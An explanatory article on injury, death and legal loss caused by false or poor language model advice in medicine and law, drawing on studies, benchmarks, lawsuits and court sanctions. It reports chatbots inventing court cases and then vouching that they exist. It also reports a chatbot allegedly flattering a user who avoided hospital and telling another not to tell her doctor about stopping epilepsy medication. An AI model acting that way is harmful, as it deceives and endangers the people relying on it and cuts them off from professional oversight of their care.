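# Material harm from false or poor language model advice in medicine and law

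## What the risk is and how wrong advice turns into harm

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to generate new text. People ask these programs whether to see a doctor about a pain, whether a landlord can evict them and where to put their savings. Some of the answers are wrong, and people who act on them can lose their health, money or legal rights.

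Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described this risk in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), before most people had used a language model. They listed 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. The ninth risk in their table, under "Misinformation Harms", is "Causing material harm by disseminating false or poor information", with medicine and law as the examples.

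Material harm here means injury, death, criminal or civil liability, or the loss of money or legal rights. It does not include merely coming to believe something untrue, which Weidinger and colleagues treated as a separate risk, their eighth. False advice states something untrue. Poor advice misleads, omits something critical or does not fit the asker's situation, though it may contain no false statements.

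Weidinger and colleagues open their section on the risk with an invented exchange. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision and asks whether their health is at risk. The model replies, "No, you are probably just hungover." A footnote explains that these are symptoms of an aneurysm and call for emergency services at once. The reply is plausible, since many people with a headache and nausea are hungover, but it is dangerous because it leaves out a life-threatening possibility. The paper also makes the general point that information can do harm by omission without being strictly false. In its more straightforward examples, a user takes the wrong dose of a drug, another trusts false advice about which drugs or weapons are legal to own and unwittingly commits a crime or loses money, and a driver follows the wrong traffic rules in a new country and crashes.

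The one cited case of a language model giving dangerous medical advice came from a test. In 2020 Nabla, a French digital health company, tried out GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, on medical tasks. In a mock session, a fictitious patient asked whether to kill themselves, and the chatbot answered, "I think you should," according to The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020). *GPT-3 Is No MD*, a newsletter summary of the same test, adds that the model recommended recycling for depression and could not add up a patient's insurance payments. *Incident 287* in the AI Incident Database notes that nobody ever deployed the system, and the database's editors have since downgraded the case from an incident to an "issue".

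Weidinger and colleagues labelled material harm from false or poor advice an "observed" risk rather than an "anticipated" one. The label was fair insofar as models plainly did produce dangerous advice. But it was premature about people relying on that advice, which they must do for it to cause material harm, because the same paper lists overreliance on human-like chatbots as "anticipated".

The conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), keeps both the risk's title and its label, and defines "observed" risks as those already evidenced in language models. It drops the headache example, the mention of financial loss and the remark about omission. It also merges the former tenth risk, that a model encourages unethical acts, into this one, and adds a countermeasure in which a developer could make the model return a blank response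 to questions in sensitive domains. Dropping the remark about omission was a loss, because the title still includes "poor" but the text no longer explains how an answer could be poor without being false.

### From a question to a loss

Suppose a woman asks a language model how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore back and does not mention that she also takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The model correctly gives the standard adult dose. She takes it and bleeds internally, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. She did not know that the warfarin mattered, and the model's reply did not include a question about other medicines. Researchers at Oxford saw the same kind of problem when they had members of the public consult chatbots about invented illnesses.

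Harm can follow when a person asks a question that leaves out important facts, gets a wrong answer, believes it and acts on it. But a wrong answer doesn't always lead to harm. A person given wrong advice about a medicine might doubt the answer, read the leaflet in the box, or take the tablets and be lucky. A count of wrong answers therefore overstates the number of injuries, and no test of the model alone can show by how much. The missing measurement is how often people rely on an answer, meaning that they act on it without checking it elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues had only indirect evidence about this, chiefly a 2012 experiment in which people put more trust in information from chatbots that seemed more human.

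The woman with the sore back got her answer directly, but errors also reach people through professionals. A doctor may copy a wrong dose into a prescription, or a lawyer may file a brief that cites court cases ChatGPT invented, as happened in the New York case Mata v. Avianca. The patient or client is then harmed by an answer they never saw. The main protection is that a professional is better able than a layperson to catch the mistake, but this works only if the professional checks the answer.

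### Why models state falsehoods

A language model estimates how probable each next word is, given the words before it. Weidinger and colleagues identified this as the root of the problem, because a sentence's likelihood is a poor guide to its truth. Text from the web includes novels, jokes and deliberate lies, and a model that imitates the web faithfully will imitate those too. Cleaning up the text would not be enough, because a model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well treat "Leila owns a cat" as likely. Truth also depends on who is speaking, where and when, and training text often does not record this. The warfarin case is a medical example of the same problem.

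This explains why a model can be wrong, but not why it so often states a guess with confidence when it could admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* the following year. Hallucination is the usual word for content that a model invents and presents as fact.

Their first result concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with random false ones, half and half, and asks which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as true if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cut-off. Kalai and colleagues proved that

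rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities drift from the frequencies in its training text. Both corrections are often small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, for example, and pretraining itself pushes δ down. Producing true statements is thus at least as hard, roughly speaking, as recognising them. Where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, a model can do both. Where there is none, it can do neither, and this holds even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting they also derived a floor: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

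By the same logic, we would expect models to be unreliable on the dose of a rarely prescribed drug or the ruling in a minor case. Invented references are harder to explain. Publications tend to appear many times in training text, so the minimum error rate for them should be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause may be the type of model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Invented court cases seem to be the same kind of error.

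The later stages of training remove some of these errors, but the way developers grade their models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave little.

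OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

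Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model attempted a question twice and gave an answer only if the two attempts agreed. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. That trade is well worth making for someone asking about a drug, but a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. Models also differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with questions about microbes that do not exist. Although "NA" was explicitly allowed as a reply, the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The lowest rate came from gpt-5-nano, a small model, which suggests that a model does not need great knowledge to decline to answer.

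This work updates the 2021 account by attributing hallucination partly to what developers choose to reward. But it covers false advice much better than poor advice. Kalai and colleagues sort answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining, a scheme they call deliberately simple, and the ibuprofen answer would count as correct.

### Whether a more accurate model can do more harm

Under the preceding risk, the spread of false beliefs, Weidinger and colleagues made a surprising claim. A model that is right 99% of the time, they wrote, is arguably a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely on it heavily. They offered no data, but some arithmetic shows what the claim requires:

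expected harmful acts = questions × error rate × reliance

The figures below are illustrative, and the reliance rates in particular are invented.

| | 50% model | 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Reliance | 1% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Right answers that people follow | 5,000 | 792,000 |

The claim holds on these numbers, but the 99% model makes one fiftieth as many errors as the 50% model, so it leads to more harmful acts only if people act on its advice more than fifty times as often. If just 2% of people acted on the 50% model's advice, the 99% model could not lead to more harmful acts even if everyone acted on its advice. Reaching 2% would not take much, since someone with a court deadline tomorrow and no money for a lawyer may well act on a bad source.

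In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues make a milder claim that is easier to defend, that better output in some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation in others. A model might be excellent on contracts but weak on immigration law. Its error rate on immigration has not fallen, so any trust users carry over from contracts adds harm, even without a fiftyfold rise.

The last row of the table gives the obvious reply to the stronger claim. People follow 792,000 correct answers from the 99% model, against 5,000 from the other. That is 787,000 more good acts for 3,000 more bad ones, so the 99% model is worse overall only if the average bad act does more than about 262 times as much harm as the average good act does good. This is surely not the case for most questions about parking fines, but it might be when the harm is a missed aneurysm and the benefit is reassurance that a hangover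 is nothing worse. The gain also depends on what people would otherwise have done, and someone who would have phoned a nurse gains little from a correct chatbot answer. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their analysis and never claimed that the 99% model was worse overall.

The rule is simpler when the alternative is no model. If acting on a wrong answer does L times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, offering the model does more good than harm once its accuracy passes L/(1 + L). How often people follow the model's advice doesn't change this threshold, as long as they are as likely to follow wrong answers as right ones, because it scales the good and the harm equally. Kalai and colleagues apply the same formula to single answers, so that a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The threshold is 75% when L is 3,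 90% when L is 9, and 99% when L is 99. When they told the four models that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 times the points a right one gained, every model scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if it had refused every question.

It is much harder to say what L should be for medical or legal advice. Weidinger and colleagues asked what accuracy, if any, would make a model safe and ethical to deploy, but did not answer. They said that higher stakes call for stricter thresholds, that people will disagree about the level and who should set it, and that in some very high-stakes uses nobody may be able to give the necessary assurance. A single figure for all uses seems unworkable. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) makes the related point that lists of risks like theirs are too broad for judging any one deployment. Even within medicine, average accuracy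 can mislead, because a model that is right 99% of the time but fails on aneurysms is a worse adviser than one that is right 95% of the time but fails on hay fever.

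## Medical advice in tests and in documented injuries

Researchers first tested language models' medical knowledge with exam questions. MedQA, the most widely used set, draws on medical licensing exams and has a pass mark of about 60%. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal et al., 2022) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6%. The best models now get nearly every question right. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, and the scoring penalizes a fatal mistake no more than a trivial one.

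Singhal and colleagues therefore also asked clinicians to judge written answers to 140 questions of the kind patients ask. The clinicians thought that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm. The figure was 5.8% for Med-PaLM, a version of the same model that the team had tuned on a few example answers from clinicians, and 6.5% for answers written by clinicians. Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's (18.7% compared with 16.1%), but only about 15% of them left out important information, compared with nearly half of Flan-PaLM's. Fewer omissions probably explain much of the drop in rated harm, which supports Weidinger and colleagues' remark that information can do harm without being false.

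OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) builds omissions into the score. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, most of them only a few messages long. The tested model writes the next reply, and a second model checks that reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

points earned ÷ points available from the positive criteria

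Suppose a user describes a sudden, terrible headache. A physician might give 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for explaining which symptoms are worrying, and subtract 8 for suggesting sleep. A reply that explains the symptoms well but recommends sleep instead of emergency care would score 5 − 8 = −3 of 15 possible points, or −20%.

Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. When it launched in May 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, then OpenAI's best model, scored 60%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% that August. HealthBench detects poor advice much better than an exam does, but its user messages are fixed, so it can't show whether a real person would have mentioned the right symptoms or understood the reply.

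### When members of the public ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of invented patients and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one description, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant.

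The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of the vignettes. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

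| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

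The models had the medical knowledge, but their users mostly didn't benefit from it. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the model users. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole vignette, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that participants left out facts. A participant with the gallstones vignette, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such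 as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

The rate then fell even more between the conversation and the final answer, from about 69% to under 34.5%. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants went on to list, 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

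In two transcripts about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but GPT-4o had some reason to respond differently. Only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a careful doctor would have asked how the headache began.

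These results undermine the use of exam scores as evidence of safety. On some vignettes, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right. The results don't show that chatbots made people less safe, since the control group chose the right level of care no more often than the people using chatbots, and that choice matters more for survival than naming the condition. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse.

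The three models are also old. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o's HealthBench score is little more than half of o3's. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A model that asked more questions could recover many of the missing facts, but it would also need to help users choose among its suggestions. A model with only better medical knowledge could still give users a confusing list.

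### A test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institution, describes the method. The team wrote 60 vignettes across 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used published guidelines to set the right urgency for each. The researchers collected 960 responses by presenting each vignette in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance and whether someone played down the symptoms.

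ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in a safety test, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also sent nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor when home care would have been enough.

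OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, while the researchers asked for a single recommendation from a single prompt. This is a fair criticism of the 52% figure, because a follow-up question, such as whether the patient is struggling to finish a sentence, might change the advice.

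But the format also made the task easier in one respect, because a physician had already selected and written down the symptoms. Bean and colleagues let participants converse with the models as much as they wanted, and the models did worse than when they were given the full vignette. So we can't assume that allowing conversation would have led to fewer missed emergencies, and it might have led to more.

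The sample is also small. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies. If ChatGPT Health misjudged all 16 versions of one emergency, that would count as 16 failures. The 52% is therefore a rough guide to performance on these cases at one point in time, and a poor estimate of how often the tool would misjudge real emergencies. It is still high enough to show that the tool had a serious weakness in less obvious emergencies.

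### Why a better diagnostician may not be a better adviser

These results can seem inconsistent with how good AI has become at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, so the results reflect much more than exam technique.

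However, in a simulated case, MAI-DxO gets an accurate answer to every question and a result for every test it orders. A person at home at night may not know which symptom matters and has no laboratory. MAI-DxO's score doesn't measure the adviser's main job in that situation, which is to decide whether the person needs tests and, if so, to persuade them to get tested.

Bean and colleagues found direct evidence that simulation can mislead. When they repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for real people. Simulated patients and real people also did well on different vignettes. MAI-DxO is strong evidence that AI can help a doctor who collects the facts and judges the answer, but much weaker evidence about a layperson using a chatbot alone.

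### Three injuries

Evidence of actual harm has to come from cases. A convincing case must show what the model advised, that the person acted on the advice, and that the action caused the injury. Three of the best-known cases differ a good deal in how well they show these things.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the clearest case of injury, a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and after consulting ChatGPT he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

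There is little doubt that bromide made him ill, but it is much less certain what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw his chat logs. His account is believable because when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with a note that context mattered but no specific health warning. But bromide is a reasonable substitute for chloride in some cleaning products, and he may have mistaken a correct answer about cleaning for advice about food.

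Chat logs exist for the case of Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, but the public has seen only what his lawyers selected. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July, says he began having dizzy spells in June 2025, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. GPT-4o told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. Within a day he was in intensive care with large blood clots in both lungs.

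The complaint quotes hospital notes that reject the diagnosis of dysautonomia, and says doctors traced the clots to his lack of movement. That would make the advice to stay in the recliner a cause of the injury. But the complaint also reports the doctors' view that smaller clots may have caused the earlier dizziness. In that case, he may already have had clots when he began staying in the recliner, and the chatbot would have contributed mainly by delaying his treatment. Both accounts are plausible, and each requires different evidence. It also matters that an emergency crew examined him after the sermon and judged him stable, and that dizziness would have kept him in the chair much of the time anyway.

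OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the whole story behind medical outcomes oversimplifies a bigger problem, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He has a point about causation in this case, but his response is a weaker answer to the quoted messages, which, if they are representative, repeatedly reassured a man who needed a doctor. There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT gave the advice and that the man relied on it, but whether this caused his medical outcome is disputed.

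The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon, is the best documented of the three. Wan had epilepsy, and the drug lamotrigine had cut her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 she learned that she would lose her job, and with job interviews ahead, she worried that the drug was impairing her speech. GPT-4o drew up a plan to take her from 400 milligrams a day to zero. The plan ran for 25 days, according to the complaint as reported by גואטה (2026) in *אל תספרי לרופא*, an Israeli news article.

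The complaint, as described in the Swedish report *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT then told her not to mention the plan to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that would have revealed it. Within days she described confusion and gaps in time that resembled her earlier seizures, and ChatGPT told her that her brain was adjusting. On 11 February 2026 she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that it was not dangerous. Acquaintances found her dead three days later.

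Some of this evidence comes from sources other than her parents' lawyers. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern at least 158 times. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. Her epilepsy specialist said that taking her off a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice. We therefore know what the advice was and have good evidence that she followed it.

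Causation is likely but unproven. This kind of death also happens to people who take their medicine. It kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and Wan's risk was probably higher because she still had seizures. But stopping an effective drug quickly makes seizures more likely, and she died just as her drug level had collapsed, so coincidence seems a much poorer explanation. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

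Newer models may well be better, but the tests above would not show whether they are. Winters and Wan each talked to GPT-4o for months. Tech Justice Law alleges that GPT-4o initially told Winters to consult a professional, but that these reminders faded as he came to rely on it. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). A test that grades one reply, or a short chat about an invented patient, can't detect whether a model's advice gets worse over months of use.

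None of these studies or cases gives a rate of injury per user. OpenAI's figures from January 2026 show more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health, but the number of injuries is unknown. If one in a million of each day's users came to serious harm, there would be about 14,600 injuries a year. A few lawsuits and case reports would be compatible with that figure or a far lower one. Winters and the man with bromide poisoning both told their doctors about ChatGPT, but an injury looks like any other when the patient doesn't mention it.

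A rate of harm would also need something to compare it with. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative may be a search engine or waiting until morning. Some people will have gone to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to, but their cases won't appear in lawsuits because they have no reason to sue.

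## Legal and financial advice in court records and tests

Unlike bad medical advice, bad legal advice often leaves a public record. Lawyers file their arguments in court, where opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes and judges respond in writing.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine", according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

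Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It replied that the answer depended on the country, then stated, without citing a case, that bankruptcy did pause the limit. He asked for case law in support, then for specific rulings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz did not ask whether the argument was right in any of the research prompts that Castel quotes.

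Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited, and it went to the court on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. In April Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, and they sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it.

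Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first sworn account suggested that this answer had reassured him before he filed, but in his second he said he had asked only in May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith. Asking ChatGPT would have been a poor check at any date, because ChatGPT had invented the case.

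The lawyers first admitted the problem on 25 May. In June, Judge Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted it in March or April, so the penalty was largely for what they did after the error.

Castel also dismissed Mata's claim, as Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) notes. ChatGPT probably wasn't what caused the dismissal, since Avianca had raised the time limit before Schwartz began his research, and an honest brief might have failed too. But Mata lost the chance to have a lawyer make the best real argument available.

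### Why a fake citation is convincing and easy to expose

ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which means volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, page 1339, a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It also supplied a docket number and the names of three real appeals judges. Every American brief uses this citation format, so a model can learn it thoroughly. But no pattern connects a page number to a particular case, and models tend to invent facts of this kind.

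The fake is easy to expose because anyone who looks up the same citation number finds a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Reading the fake opinion would also have exposed it, since it starts with a widow's claim over a death and turns into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Looking up a citation proves only that the case exists, so someone has to read the decision to check that it supports the point. The *Varghese* text also cited real decisions for points they did not contain, including one about lawyers' misconduct that it used as authority on bankruptcy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds another kind of mistake, an argument that hurts the client in a way that is easy to miss, which could appear in a brief even if every case were real and accurately quoted.

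### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases.

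Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the October version. Of the 1,492 decisions from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The worldwide count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Some of the fall will disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Still, the daily rate in the fourth quarter was well under half that of the first, and he would have to find many more decisions to close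 that gap.

The count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. In one of the exceptions, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained anything invented. Charlotin's own checking software found at least two invented items.

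There is also no figure for the total number of filings prepared with AI, so the database can't give an error rate. AI use is clearly widespread. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That seems right about the cases courts have caught, but his data can't show how many bad citations went unnoticed.

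Most lawyers whom courts catch filing AI errors work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms also make up most of the profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers make the mistake more often. That is plausible, though, because they have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less money for databases. Schwartz's firm, for example, subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis.

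### Who pays

The clearest loss to a client occurred in a New York trademark case. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company sued by the toymaker Flycatcher. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim, but 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, another defendant's lawyer, sent him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief, but Feldman instead asked MacMull to check his next draft.

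Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* (2026) reports that Feldman's written explanation to the court attributed a quotation to the Mata decision that does not appear there. While he waited for his hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. The court will set the damages later.

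Affable may have done nothing wrong, but American courts generally treat clients as bound by what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy now is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's refusal to check his filings and to admit what he had done, not to AI as such. If he had withdrawn the first brief when MacMull wrote to him, Affable would probably still have had a defence to argue.

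Finding the errors also costs money. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that he gave the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The judge had already imposed case-terminating sanctions on him, which matches Feldman's case.

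Opponents often get less than that. Avianca did not ask for its costs, and the $5,000 in its case went to the court. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, but it mixes fines with fee awards, so it is a poor measure of what opponents recover. Courts also spend time on these cases that nobody compensates them for. Failla's opinion is 33 pages long, and almost all of it is about Feldman's conduct.

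The consequences for lawyers depend heavily on how they respond. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to check a brief that AI had largely written and for being less than forthcoming about it. About a fifth of the American decisions involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

Lawyers who receive the most severe professional penalties tend to have done much more than cite invented cases. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge demanded copies of the cases, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked her at a hearing. He fined her $7,500.

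But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes a complaint covering five client matters. Wilson owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including $625,000 for malpractice in a dispute over a roof, and the fine for the fake cases was about 1% of that debt. Her suspension is therefore weak evidence that fake citations alone will end a career. Her client in the Cleveland case fared better than Affable, because the judge declined to hold the client in contempt and sent the lawsuit back to the state court.

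### Tests of legal answers

Tests can measure how often a model gets the law wrong, which court records can't. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote the opinion, and others asked for the central holding. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not fit the legal facts. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on those of the lowest federal courts, possibly because models learn best what people write about most. They also tended to accept false assumptions in a question.

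These figures are dated because the models are several generations old and answered from memory, while many current tools look things up. The makers of legal research software had promised that this would solve the problem. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first fetch documents from a legal database and then write an answer based on them.

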